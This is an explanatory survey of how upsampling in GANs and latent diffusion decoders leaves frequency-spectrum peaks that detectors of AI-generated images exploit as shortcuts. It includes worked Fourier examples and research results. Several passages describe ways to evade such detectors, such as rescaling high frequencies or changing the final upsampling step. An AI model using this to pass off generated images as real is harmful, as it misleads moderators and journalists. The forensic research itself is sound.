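# Upsampling artifacts in the frequency spectrum as shortcuts in detectors of AI-generated images

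## What do detectors of AI-generated images look for, and when is a cue a shortcut?

A detector of AI-generated images is a program that labels a picture as either a real photograph or the output of an AI model. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of both kinds of picture. Engineers do not specify which features the network should use, and many of the resulting detectors respond to faint regularities in the pixels that people cannot see. One of the best-studied regularities comes from upsampling, the step in which an image generator enlarges a small grid of numbers, usually by doubling its width and height, as it builds a full-size picture. Upsampling can leave a weak repeating pattern across the whole image. This pattern makes some generated images easy to detect, but another generator may not produce it, and shrinking or compressing the picture can destroy it.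 A detector that depends on the pattern may therefore do very well on the usual tests and badly elsewhere. Machine learning researchers call a decision rule that behaves this way a shortcut.

In the standard research setting, the detector receives only the pixel values, without a caption, account name or file history. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, which a threshold converts into a label. Moderators use detectors to screen uploads in bulk, journalists to check a single picture before publication, and forensic examiners to support a finding that someone may later contest. Examiners also need a reason for the finding, which a score does not supply. Yildirim (2026) points out in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that commercial detectors can raise false alarms and often don't show users the reasoning behind a verdict.

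Looking at an image unaided has become a poor alternative to using a detector. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das at the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to chance. In a separate web experiment, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users judged 20 pictures per session and told Midjourney images from real photographs with 54% accuracy. The paper suggests that people overrate their ability because they remember the pictures they guessed correctly and mostly don't notice the ones that fooled them.

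Other tests have produced higher figures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. Hullman and Groh (2025) ran an experiment with 50,444 participants, 450 diffusion-model images and 149 real ones. They found that accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the type of flaw in the picture, how long it stayed on screen and whether a person had selected the generated images. Any single percentage, including Epoch AI's, therefore depends on the choice of pictures as well as the skill of the viewers.

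Distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other flaws that viewers once relied on have largely disappeared, according to an expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026). Practice can help. Yildirim describes an Australian National University study in which 45 participants worked through six blocks of 96 exercises. They learned whether each face was real and rated it for broad qualities such as symmetry and memorability, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. But few people will sit through such a course, and the study dealt only with faces, so a cue that a machine can read in a picture of any subject is appealing.

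### The generators

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generator trained against a second network. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the second network estimates whether a picture is a photograph or came from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the generator so that the second network errs more often and adjusting the second network so that it errs less. Many GANs start with a small grid, typically 4 by 4, and enlarge it repeatedly. Each enlargement is an upsampling step, and six doublings take the grid to 256 by 256 pixels. ProGAN and StyleGAN, which detection researchers use heavily, work this way.

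A diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise that engineers have added to photographs in varying amounts. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until an image remains. A pixel-space diffusion model works directly on the pixels, which takes a lot of computation for large pictures because every step processes the full grid.

A latent diffusion model avoids much of that computation by removing the noise in a compressed space. This requires an autoencoder, which *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes as two networks: an encoder *f* that compresses a picture *x* into a shorter code, *z = f(x)*, and a decoder *g* that approximately rebuilds the picture, *x̂ = g(z)*. Training minimises the average squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Latent diffusion models commonly use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which adds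 a term to this training objective that pushes the codes towards a smooth bell-shaped distribution, so that codes drawn at random still decode to something sensible. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, encode a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the picture holds.

The diffusion process in such a model produces only the code, which the decoder upsamples to make the image. The decoder would process the code of a real photograph in the same way, so researchers can encode a photograph and decode it again to get an autoencoder copy. The copy's content comes from the photograph, but it still carries whatever statistical trace the decoder leaves. Experiments can therefore use these copies to separate the decoder's trace from everything else about a generated image.

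### The spectrum of an image

Traces of upsampling are often easier to find in an image's spectrum than in the image itself. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each a regular alternation of light and dark with its own spacing and direction, and the spectrum gives the strength of each wave. A clear sky changes gradually across the frame, so it consists almost entirely of widely spaced waves, called low frequencies. Fine detail such as grass or hair requires closely spaced waves, called high frequencies. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent, the Nyquist frequency, is one cycle every two pixels, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one.

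Suppose someone darkens every eighth column of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Because the stripes repeat at a fixed interval, their strength collects at a few points in the spectrum, at one eighth of a cycle per pixel and multiples of that. The detail in the photograph is irregular and spreads over many frequencies, so the stripes stand out as bright isolated points, or spectral peaks. In *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?*, Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) show similar peaks in GAN images, attribute them to upsampling and note that natural images lack them. They also average the spectra of many images, which makes the peaks clearer because the subject changes from image to image while the pattern stays the same.

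### Kinds of cue, and the meaning of a shortcut

A spectral peak is only one cue that may distinguish generated images from photographs in a training set, and it helps to sort the possible cues by origin.

Some cues are marks of generation, meaning they exist because a model invented the content. Faces that lack normal symmetry are a visible example. Gragnaniello and colleagues also mention that an early detection method exploited a less obvious one, the limited range of intensities in GAN images, which lacked the overexposed and underexposed areas of real photographs.

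Other cues are marks of processing that generation happens to involve, such as decoder traces and upsampling patterns. If the same processing leaves the mark on a real photograph, the mark does not depend on invented content. Whether a cue depends on invented content matters in inpainting, where a model repaints part of a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene alone. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that existing general-purpose detectors fail to locate the repainted part and respond instead to VAE traces spread over the whole picture.

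A third source of cues is the way a dataset was collected, which is unrelated to the generators. Dataset builders have often taken their real and generated images from different places, a practice that *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes as usual in early training protocols. If the photographs in a collection are JPEG files and the generated images are not, traces of JPEG compression are enough to separate the two groups. Such differences can mask the traces of synthesis. *RobustSora* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, lists compression, lighting and the colours typical of a particular dataset among the misleading cues that researchers have found in detectors of forged faces.

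The standard account of shortcuts comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In the paper's example, an image classifier recognises cows in pasture but fails on a cow at the beach, because it has learned to treat grass as a sign of "cow".

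The example illustrates a way to classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fit the training images. Fewer also work on new images from the same distribution, which researchers in practice obtain by randomly splitting one collection into a training part and a test part. Shortcuts are rules that pass this test but fail when the test images differ systematically from the training images, whereas the intended rule continues to work. Researchers who test only on images from the same distribution can't tell the grass rule from the cow rule, because both earn the same score.

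Training does not favor the intended rule over any other that reliably separates the classes. Larger datasets do not solve this problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that systematic biases persist in very large collections, and that the shortcut features found so far include high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

A harder test for a detector might use images from a generator absent from the training set, or images that a social network has resized and recompressed. A cue's origin alone does not determine whether it will work on these images. A cue that arose by accident from how the training images were collected will almost certainly fail, but so will a genuine trace of generation that only one model leaves. A trace left by a decoder could remain useful for years if new generators keep the same decoder.

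The idea of a shortcut is also harder to apply to generated images than to cows. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have clear expectations of it. People can describe what makes an animal a cow, but nobody can describe in similar terms what makes a picture generated once the visible flaws are gone. *RobustSora* calls the upsampling cue in GAN images "a textbook shortcut", and whether that label fits depends partly on which rule people intended the detector to learn.

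### How researchers score a detector

Applying the definition requires a way to measure doing well on one test and failing on another, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect.

Accuracy is the share of images that the detector labels correctly. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced test, which has equal numbers of real and generated images. Accuracy depends on the threshold, which researchers commonly fix at a score of 0.5, so a detector that ranks images well can still have low accuracy if the threshold is poorly chosen. Gragnaniello and colleagues' baseline detector reached an accuracy of 82.6% on high-resolution StyleGAN faces. With a threshold that mislabeled 5% of real images as generated, the same detector caught 93.7% of those faces, which would give an accuracy of about 94% on a balanced test.

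AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Its weakness is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones no platform would adopt, such as those that would flag a third of all photographs.

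The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to what a user needs than the AUC. At 5% false alarms, it is the share of generated images that the detector catches when the threshold flags 5% of real images. Random scores would catch 5%. A detector with a respectable AUC can still have a modest detection rate. If the scores of real and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of about 57% at 5% false alarms and about 30% at 1%.

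Gragnaniello and colleagues found this kind of gap when they tested seven detectors on GANs absent from the training data. On low-resolution images, several detectors exceeded an AUC of 0.9, but accuracy at the fixed threshold was much worse. At false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, only some detectors still caught a good share of the generated images.

They argue that systematic screening of media requires very low false-alarm rates, and a simple calculation supports this. If a platform receives a million images, 1% of them generated, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate correctly flags 9,000 generated images and wrongly flags 49,500 photographs. About five in six flags are then mistakes. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate and the same detection rate, the detector would flag more photographs (9,900) than generated images.

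## How does upsampling leave a regular pattern, and can a generator avoid it?

Upsampling causes spectral peaks in GAN images because the usual ways of filling an enlarged grid treat odd and even columns slightly differently. Researchers worked out the mechanism between 2016 and 2020, when most work on generated images dealt with GANs. They then disagreed about whether a generator could avoid the pattern.

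### Uneven overlap in the pixels

In 2016, many generated pictures still had a checkerboard pattern that people could see up close. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced it to transposed convolution, which multiplies each value in the small grid by a set of learned weights, called a filter, and adds the results to a patch of the large grid. Each patch is as wide as the filter. The stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring patches, so a generator that doubles the width of a grid uses a stride of 2.

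Suppose a row of values a, b, c is enlarged using a filter of size 3 with weights w₀, w₁, w₂. The patches start two positions apart but are three wide, so each overlaps the next by one position. Away from the edge, the enlarged row reads a·w₂ + b·w₀, then b·w₁, then b·w₂ + c·w₀, then c·w₁, and so on. The outputs alternate between the sum of two products and a single product. If every weight is 1, a flat row of 10s becomes 20, 10, 20, 10.

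In a picture the same thing happens along both the rows and the columns, and the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions, some two and some only one. The largest count is therefore four times the smallest, compared with twice the smallest in a single row.

A generator could in principle learn weights that compensate. The filter [0.5, 1, 0.5] does so exactly, because positions with two contributions receive 0.5 + 0.5 and the others receive 1. But a generator combines the outputs of many filters, and balancing all of them restricts what they can compute. Odena and colleagues observed that, in practice, networks have difficulty avoiding the pattern completely.

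Choosing a filter size that is a multiple of the stride makes the counts equal. With size 4 and stride 2, every output receives exactly two contributions. The pattern can still appear, because half of the positions use w₀ and w₂ while the other half use w₁ and w₃. Liu and Liu (2026) state in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* that a flat input stays flat only if the weights used at each kind of position have the same sum. For this filter, that means w₀ + w₂ = w₁ + w₃. The layer's design does not enforce this. Odena and colleagues found that models with equal counts often learned filters that produced a similar, milder pattern.

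They also explained why the checkerboard was most visible in strong colours. Each layer adds a learned constant to its output, and this constant can supply the average colour without the filter. A strong colour such as bright red is far from the average, so the filter has to contribute more, and the effect of any unevenness in its weights grows in proportion.

They replaced transposed convolution in some or all of a GAN's upsampling layers. The replacement enlarged the grid by nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies each value into the new positions beside it, and then applied an ordinary convolution. When the last two layers still used transposed convolution, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used it, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. When every layer used the replacement, no pattern was visible.

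The comparison gave the same result before any training, when the weights were still random. The checkerboard therefore came from the way the network builds an image, and did not require the photographs or the contest between the two networks. The replacement also removed the checkerboard from a style-transfer network, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting and is not a GAN. However, Odena and colleagues judged all of these results by eye, and a pattern too weak to see could still be present.

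### The same pattern in the spectrum

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, moved the analysis to the frequency spectrum and used the spectrum as a detector's input. They started from the fact that transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to placing a zero after every value in a row, then running the learned filter over the longer row. Inserting the zeros changes the spectrum in a precise way, even without the filter.

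Let the short row have N values x(0), …, x(N−1). Its Fourier transform is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·kn/N), for k = 0, …, N−1.

Zero insertion gives a row x′ of length 2N with x′(2n) = x(n) and zeros elsewhere. Only the even positions contribute to its transform, so

X′(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·k·2n/2N) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·kn/N).

The twos cancel, and for k below N this is X(k). Raising k by N multiplies each term by e^(−2πi·n), which equals 1 for every whole number n. So X′(k + N) = X(k), and the longer row's spectrum contains the short row's spectrum twice.

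For example, the row [3, 1, 2, 2] has the Fourier transform [8, 1+i, 2, 1−i]. The first entry, 8, is the sum of the values and represents the row's overall brightness. Inserting a zero after each value gives [3, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0], and the transform becomes [8, 1+i, 2, 1−i, 8, 1+i, 2, 1−i], which is the original transform repeated. The 8 now also appears in the fifth entry, at the Nyquist frequency of half a cycle per pixel, where it represents a strong alternation between neighbouring pixels.

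The filter then has to remove the unwanted copy. A filter multiplies each frequency component by its response at that frequency. At zero frequency the response is the sum of the weights, and at the Nyquist frequency it is the sum with alternating signs. Nearest-neighbour scaling is the same as zero insertion followed by the fixed filter [1, 1], which turns the example into [3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2]. Its response at the Nyquist frequency is 1 − 1 = 0, so the peak vanishes. A learned filter with final weights of [1, 0.9] would have a response of 0.1 there and would leave a peak of 0.8, compared with a value of 15.2 at zero frequency.

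| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | After zero insertion | After filter [1, 1] | After filter [1, 0.9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 1/8 | 1.41 | 2.61 | 2.48 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| 3/8 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1/2 (Nyquist) | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The table lists the strength of each frequency in the example, except the mirror-image entries above the Nyquist frequency. The peak disappears only when the weights at even positions have the same sum as those at odd positions, which is the condition for a flat input to stay flat.

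In two dimensions, zero insertion produces four copies of the spectrum. The average brightness reappears at the Nyquist frequency horizontally, vertically and in both directions at once. These correspond to vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard in the image.

Even a much better balanced filter leaves a large peak. Suppose the learned filter is [1, 0.99]. In a mid-grey area (level 128 out of 255), the columns then alternate between about 0.6 levels above and below the average, which nobody would notice. Over the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 picture, these deviations add up to about 42,000 at the Nyquist frequency. Random grain that typically shifts each pixel by five levels adds up to only about 1,300 there.

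Nearest-neighbour scaling also leaves some of the copy in the spectrum. The short row in the example could not represent any frequency above 1/4 cycle per new pixel, so the value of 1.08 at 3/8 comes entirely from the copy. Zhang and colleagues noted that this fixed filter suppresses the marks better than transposed convolution does, but not completely. A filter that cut the high frequencies more would blur the picture, and the blur would also be easy to detect.

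### Several doublings in a row

A generator that doubles its grid several times leaves peaks at several frequencies. After one doubling, a flat row can contain waves at 0 and 1/2 cycle per pixel. The next doubling spreads these waves over twice as many pixels, which halves their frequencies to 0 and 1/4. Zero insertion then adds a copy of each, shifted by 1/2, so peaks can appear at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A third doubling repeats both steps, so peaks can appear at every multiple of 1/8.

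On a pixel grid, a wave at 3/4 cycle per pixel is the same as a wave at 1/4 running in the opposite direction. After three doublings, the distinct frequencies above zero are therefore 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2. The strongest are often those that correspond to an obvious pattern in the image. A two-pixel pattern from the last doubling appears at 1/2. One from the second doubling has been stretched to four pixels and appears at 1/4, and one from the first has been stretched to eight pixels and appears at 1/8. This agrees with the two-pixel and four-pixel patterns that Odena and colleagues saw. Zhang and colleagues showed a face from a generator with two upsampling steps, and its spectrum had bright spots at 1/4 cycle per pixel.

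Later filters change the strength of a peak from an earlier upsampling step, but they don't necessarily remove it. For example, the filter [1, 1] cancels the Nyquist frequency but passes a wave at 1/4 cycle per pixel at about 71% of the strength it gives to zero frequency. A generator's output can therefore contain a pattern from an earlier step even if the final step adds none.

The sequence of enlargements determines where peaks can appear in the spectrum. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) reports the same for music generators, whose peak positions depend on the architecture and not on the training data or the learned weights. For synthetic speech, Liu and Liu studied OpenVoice V2, a voice-cloning system that outputs 22,050 samples per second. The last two strides of its decoder are both 2, so they calculated that it could leave a tone at a quarter of the output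 rate, or 5,512.5 Hz. The learned filters determine how strong each peak is.

### The claim that generators cannot match real spectra

By 2020 the debate had moved from individual peaks to the overall shape of the spectrum. Researchers study this shape by averaging the strength of all waves with the same spacing, whatever their direction, which reduces the two-dimensional spectrum to a single curve. They often scale the frequency axis so that 1 is the corner of the spectrum, where a wave reaches the Nyquist frequency both horizontally and vertically. For photographs, the curve falls steadily, roughly as a power of the frequency.

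Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, argued that common upsampling methods prevent generators from reproducing this curve, whatever the architecture. They tested a single upsampling step in isolation by halving the size of an image and training a small autoencoder to restore it. Transposed convolution added a large amount of high-frequency noise. Interpolation, which fills the new positions from neighbouring values, left too little high-frequency content.

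A small filter after the upsampling step could not remove the unwanted copy of the spectrum. A symmetric filter [a, b, a] has the response b + 2a·cos θ, where θ runs from 0 at zero frequency to π at the Nyquist frequency. This response is a single gentle cosine curve, while the unwanted copy fills the whole upper half of the range. Durall and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the output's spectral curve and the average curve of real images. Even with a heavy penalty, neither one 3 by 3 filter nor three in a row corrected the spectrum. Three 5 by 5 filters with the penalty greatly reduced the error.

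The paper also showed that, with larger filters and the spectral penalty, four kinds of GAN trained on celebrity faces produced average spectral curves close to the curve for real images. The failure named in its full title therefore applied to generators as people then built and trained them.

Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, reported a similar fault in five generators, including ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. They examined the top quarter of the scaled frequency range, from 0.75 to 1. In photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the strength initially fell as about the inverse fourth power of the frequency. In most of the generated images, it hardly fell. StyleGAN2 was an exception at this threshold, but its curve also flattened nearer the end of the range.

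They called this a "systematic shortcoming" and built a detector on it. The detector fits a power law to the end of each image's curve and uses only two numbers, the height of the curve and its rate of decay. It labels an image by a vote among the five most similar training examples. It was 99.2% accurate on uncompressed images at the highest resolution, with 100 training images from most of the sources.

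Dzanic and colleagues did not think upsampling was the main cause of the flat curves. They preferred an explanation from earlier theoretical work, in which the weights of a small filter link neighbouring frequencies, especially high ones, so that a network cannot adjust one without changing the others. They also defeated their own detector by rescaling the high frequencies of a finished image to match those of a photograph, which made the detector classify the image as real without visibly changing it. This showed that the mark could be removed after generation, but not whether a generator could avoid making it.

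### Changing only the last step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) answered with a counterexample in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned that a grid half the final width cannot represent the final image's highest frequencies, so a fault at those frequencies most likely comes from the last upsampling step. They therefore changed only that step in each generator and kept the training method the same.

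Their main tests used three GANs that had the same architecture but different training objectives and generated celebrity faces of 128 by 128 pixels. The standard version of each GAN ended in a transposed convolution with a 4 by 4 filter. In the other versions, the researchers replaced this step with zero insertion, nearest-neighbour scaling or bilinear scaling, which fills new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. They followed each replacement with either a single filter (3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7) or three 5 by 5 filters in series. Including the standard versions, they ran 39 experiments.

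Of the 24 variants with nearest-neighbour or bilinear scaling, 22 matched the spectral decay of real images. No variant with zero insertion did, even with the largest filters. Image quality stayed comparable to that of the standard versions. Many of the successful and failed variants differed only in zero insertion, which is strong evidence that it caused the excess at the highest frequencies in these GANs.

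The change also defeated the detector of Dzanic and colleagues. For each GAN, Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained the detector on images from the standard version and then tested it on the variants. It detected between 68% and nearly 100% of the images from the zero-insertion variants, but never more than 0.5% of those from the nearest-neighbour and bilinear variants. The results were similar in a test on pictures of bedrooms.

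The results were less consistent for StarGAN, which edits existing photographs. At 256 by 256 pixels, only bilinear scaling matched the decay in real images. Nearest-neighbour scaling left a discrepancy, and the detector caught 52% of the resulting images. The paper does not explain the difference, and it states that changing the last step will not always work. Its aim was only to show that the fault is not built into all generators of this kind, and the successful cases are enough for that.

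They also found that the published code of Durall and colleagues combined the spectral penalty with nearest-neighbour scaling and three 5 by 5 filters in the last step. Without the penalty, the same scaling and filters matched real spectra in two of the three GANs. Some of the improvement that Durall and colleagues credited to the penalty may have come from the scaling method.

The success is limited because both the curves and the detector in this study cover only the top quarter of the scaled frequency range. A four-pixel stripe, the usual trace of the second-to-last doubling, has a scaled frequency of about 0.35, well below that range. An image can therefore have the right decay at the highest frequencies and still contain spectral peaks from earlier upsampling steps.

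### Why training does not remove the pattern

Training doesn't balance the filters that follow zero insertion, even though they are learned. Chandrasegaran and colleagues suggested that this is because a GAN's objective doesn't directly constrain the spectrum. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tested whether a suitable objective would be enough.

In one experiment, a ProGAN generator was trained without the discriminator, the network that judges the images, to reproduce ten given pictures as exactly as possible. One set of pictures was artificial, with equally strong low-frequency and high-frequency content. Generators with bilinear scaling had trouble with the high frequencies throughout training, and those with nearest-neighbour scaling learned them late. Generators with zero insertion learned both at about the same speed, but left an error at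 the very highest frequency. Interpolation thus suppresses the checkerboard by making all fine detail harder to produce, which does little harm in photographs because they contain little high-frequency content.

Schwarz and colleagues then changed the training objective. The ordinary objective was the squared difference between pixels, which by a standard theorem is proportional to the squared difference between spectra, so a weak peak hardly affects it. In the worked example, the leftover peak has a square of 0.64, while the zero-frequency value has a square of 231. The researchers added a term that compares the logarithms of the two spectral curves, so that a tenfold error counts the same whether the correct value is large or tiny.

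With this term, the learned filters removed the peak that zero insertion had caused. The architecture can therefore produce images without the pattern, which persists because the usual objective barely penalises it. This also explains why larger filters alone did not help Chandrasegaran and colleagues' zero-insertion variants. The generator had more capacity to correct the error, but the objective penalised the error no more than before.

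A complete GAN is harder to correct because the generator never receives a target image. Schwarz and colleagues added a second discriminator that received only the spectral curve. In ProGAN, this sharply reduced the peak from zero insertion, although the highest frequencies stayed slightly too strong. They also tested a classifier that used the decay of the curve and was trained on the generator's own images. On small images of faces, it was 66% accurate for zero insertion and 57% for bilinear scaling.

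StyleGAN2 was more resistant to the extra judge, which reduced the accuracy of the same kind of classifier only from 99% to 94% on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. For dogs, accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but the images also became less realistic, as a standard measure of their distance from real images rose from 7.4 to 12.1.

The StyleGAN2 result is also hard to explain by the generator's upsampling alone. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear scaling, which should leave too little high-frequency content, yet its images have a peak at the highest frequency. Schwarz and colleagues suspected the judging network, which shrinks each image as it processes it and so passes a distorted training signal back to the generator. Odena and colleagues had similarly found in 2016 that generated images had strong two-pixel patterns when the first layer of the judging network skipped every second position, and very mild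 ones when the layer skipped none.

### What interpolation leaves behind

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison of interpolation methods in a large GAN, in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*. They noted that ProGAN and StyleGAN had already replaced transposed convolution with interpolation, which removed the visible checkerboard but left grid-like patterns in the average spectra of their images. They trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom images at 256 by 256 pixels. One used nearest-neighbour scaling. The other two smoothed the enlarged grid, one with the filter [1, 2, 1], which they call bilinear, and the other with the wider filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], which they call binomial.

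Wider smoothing gave cleaner spectra. A linear classifier using the strengths of the frequencies was 98.2% accurate on the nearest-neighbour version, 86.0% on the bilinear one and 84.2% on the binomial one. When it used pixels instead, its accuracy was 74.8%, 62.1% and 52.6%, the last close to chance. With the widest smoothing, the classifier could barely detect the pattern from pixels but could still detect much of it from the spectrum.

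The binomial version looked clean in a plot of its average spectrum, so Frank and colleagues checked which frequencies the classifier relied on. The largest weights still formed a grid. A small neural network that took the same frequencies as input reached 100% accuracy on all three versions. The researchers concluded that the marks come from a structural problem in how GANs build large images from small codes, and therefore predicted that their detection method would remain usable.

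These results are compatible with those of Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who tested whether the highest frequencies decay at the right rate. The classifier here was given the whole spectrum and trained on images from the same version of the generator it was later tested on. It can therefore detect a generator whose high frequencies decay correctly. Correcting the decay may be enough to evade a particular detector, but it doesn't make the images statistically identical to photographs.

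Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, report a mark that doesn't depend on zero insertion in the last step. They found that the spectral curve of generated images turns upwards at its extreme end, in a broad rise rather than an isolated peak, while that of real images keeps falling. The upturn appeared in images from GANs and diffusion models, and in autoencoder copies of photographs.

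They attribute it to the activation functions, the nonlinear operations that a network applies to each value after a convolution. A convolution can only strengthen or weaken the waves already in its input, but a nonlinear operation can create new ones. For example, squaring the wave cos(kt) gives ½ + ½·cos(2kt), which has twice the frequency. A network alternates convolutions and activations many times, so new high-frequency waves can build up from layer to layer.

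To test this, Li and colleagues removed the activation functions from a trained autoencoder decoder and left its weights unchanged. The upturn practically disappeared. When the decoder kept its activations but had random weights, the upturn shrank to between a third and a half of its usual size, so training also contributes to it. Eight other autoencoders gave consistent results. This evidence suggests the proposed cause but doesn't settle it, because removing the activations disrupts everything else the decoder has learned to do, and the mathematical model behind the explanation leaves out upsampling.

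Developers of audio generators are already trying to remove both sources of artifacts. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) presents a sound decoder with redesigned upsampling and activation functions, because correcting the upsampling alone left other artifacts.

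## Do diffusion models leave the same marks as GANs?

Some diffusion models do. A latent diffusion model uses an upsampling decoder to turn its result into pixels, and its images usually have spectral peaks like those of GANs. Images from pixel-space diffusion models mostly lack these peaks but tend to contain too little fine detail. The autoencoder in a latent diffusion model also loses fine detail, especially the random noise that a camera sensor adds to a photograph, so its images can have both the peaks and the missing detail.

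### Pixel-space diffusion models

*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models. All ten were trained on the same bedroom photographs and produced 256×256-pixel images, so subject matter could not explain differences between their spectra. Four of the diffusion models (DDPM, IDDPM, ADM and PNDM) work directly on pixels. The fifth, LDM, is the latent diffusion model on which Stable Diffusion is based.

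For each generator, the researchers converted 10,000 images to greyscale, subtracted a smoothed copy of each image to suppress the scene, and averaged the resulting spectra. All five GANs had a regular grid of peaks. The four pixel-space diffusion models had almost no visible grid, and their spectra looked much more like those of the real photographs. LDM had a clear grid, although weaker than the GANs' grids.

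This result was not obvious, because pixel-space models also upsample. Their usual network, a U-Net, shrinks the noisy image and enlarges it again at every denoising step. Ricker and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, because LDM's autoencoder learned partly from a discriminator, as a GAN does. Schwarz and colleagues had also suspected the discriminator in StyleGAN2. But LDM is also the only one of the five models with a separate decoder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

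Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, studied more generators and concluded that none was yet free of artifacts. They measured autocorrelation, which shows how similar pixels a fixed distance apart are. It contains the same information as the power spectrum (the squared strength of each frequency) but makes some weak patterns easier to see. Even GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model without an autoencoder, showed a periodic pattern, so the lack of a grid in Ricker and colleagues' four models doesn't generalize to every pixel-space model.

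A periodic pattern can also come from the training photographs. Corvi and colleagues found an eight-pixel pattern in ADM's bedroom images and traced it to the training photographs, which were all JPEG files. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the model had learned to reproduce the traces of those blocks. The traces were barely visible in ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and a version of ADM trained on it did not produce them. Ricker and colleagues used the same bedroom collection, so generated images with its JPEG traces would have looked normal beside the real photographs.

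The pixel-space models differed from photographs more clearly in the overall shape of the spectrum. Most of the GANs had too much power at the highest frequencies, while the diffusion models tended to have too little towards the upper end, most clearly DDPM, IDDPM and ADM. LDM was the only diffusion model with the excess at the highest frequencies that is typical of GANs.

Ricker and colleagues followed ADM through its 1,000 denoising steps to find out where the detail was lost. The spectrum was closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, when the picture was still visibly noisy. The last steps removed this noise but also too much high-frequency content.

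They attribute the shortfall to the training objective. Fine detail forms in the last few denoising steps, which are also the hardest to learn. The objective derived from probability theory gives these steps a large weight, but it is difficult to optimise, so developers commonly use a simpler one that weights all steps equally. IDDPM and ADM give the last steps slightly more weight than DDPM does, and their spectra were closer to the real one. Using more steps also reduced the shortfall. ADM's ImageNet images, however, had too much high-frequency content, possibly because their makers used 250 steps instead of 1,000.

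These differences affect detection. A detector that Gragnaniello and colleagues had trained on ProGAN images caught 99.7% of the GAN images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 25.7% of the diffusion images. Another detector, retrained on diffusion images, detected images from the same models almost perfectly, so the images contained usable marks. At the same false-alarm rate, a version trained on all five diffusion models caught 94% of GAN images, while one trained on all five GANs caught 26% of diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues infer that training on GANs leads a detector to rely on marks specific to GANs. However, the diffusion training set included LDM, whose grid may have helped the detector recognise GAN images.

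### Peaks from the decoder of a latent diffusion model

Corvi and colleagues compared three versions of LDM. Two had decoders that enlarge the code's width and height fourfold, and their spectral peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. The third had a decoder that enlarges both eightfold, and its peaks lay at multiples of 1/8. A GAN that doubles the width and height two or three times would produce peaks at the same frequencies, respectively.

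Such peaks can be hard to see in a single image's spectrum because the scene dominates it. Corvi and colleagues therefore ran each image through a neural network that removes weak noise, then subtracted the result from the original. The remainder, called a noise residual, is mostly fine, noise-like detail. They then averaged the power spectra of the residuals from 1,000 images made by the same generator.

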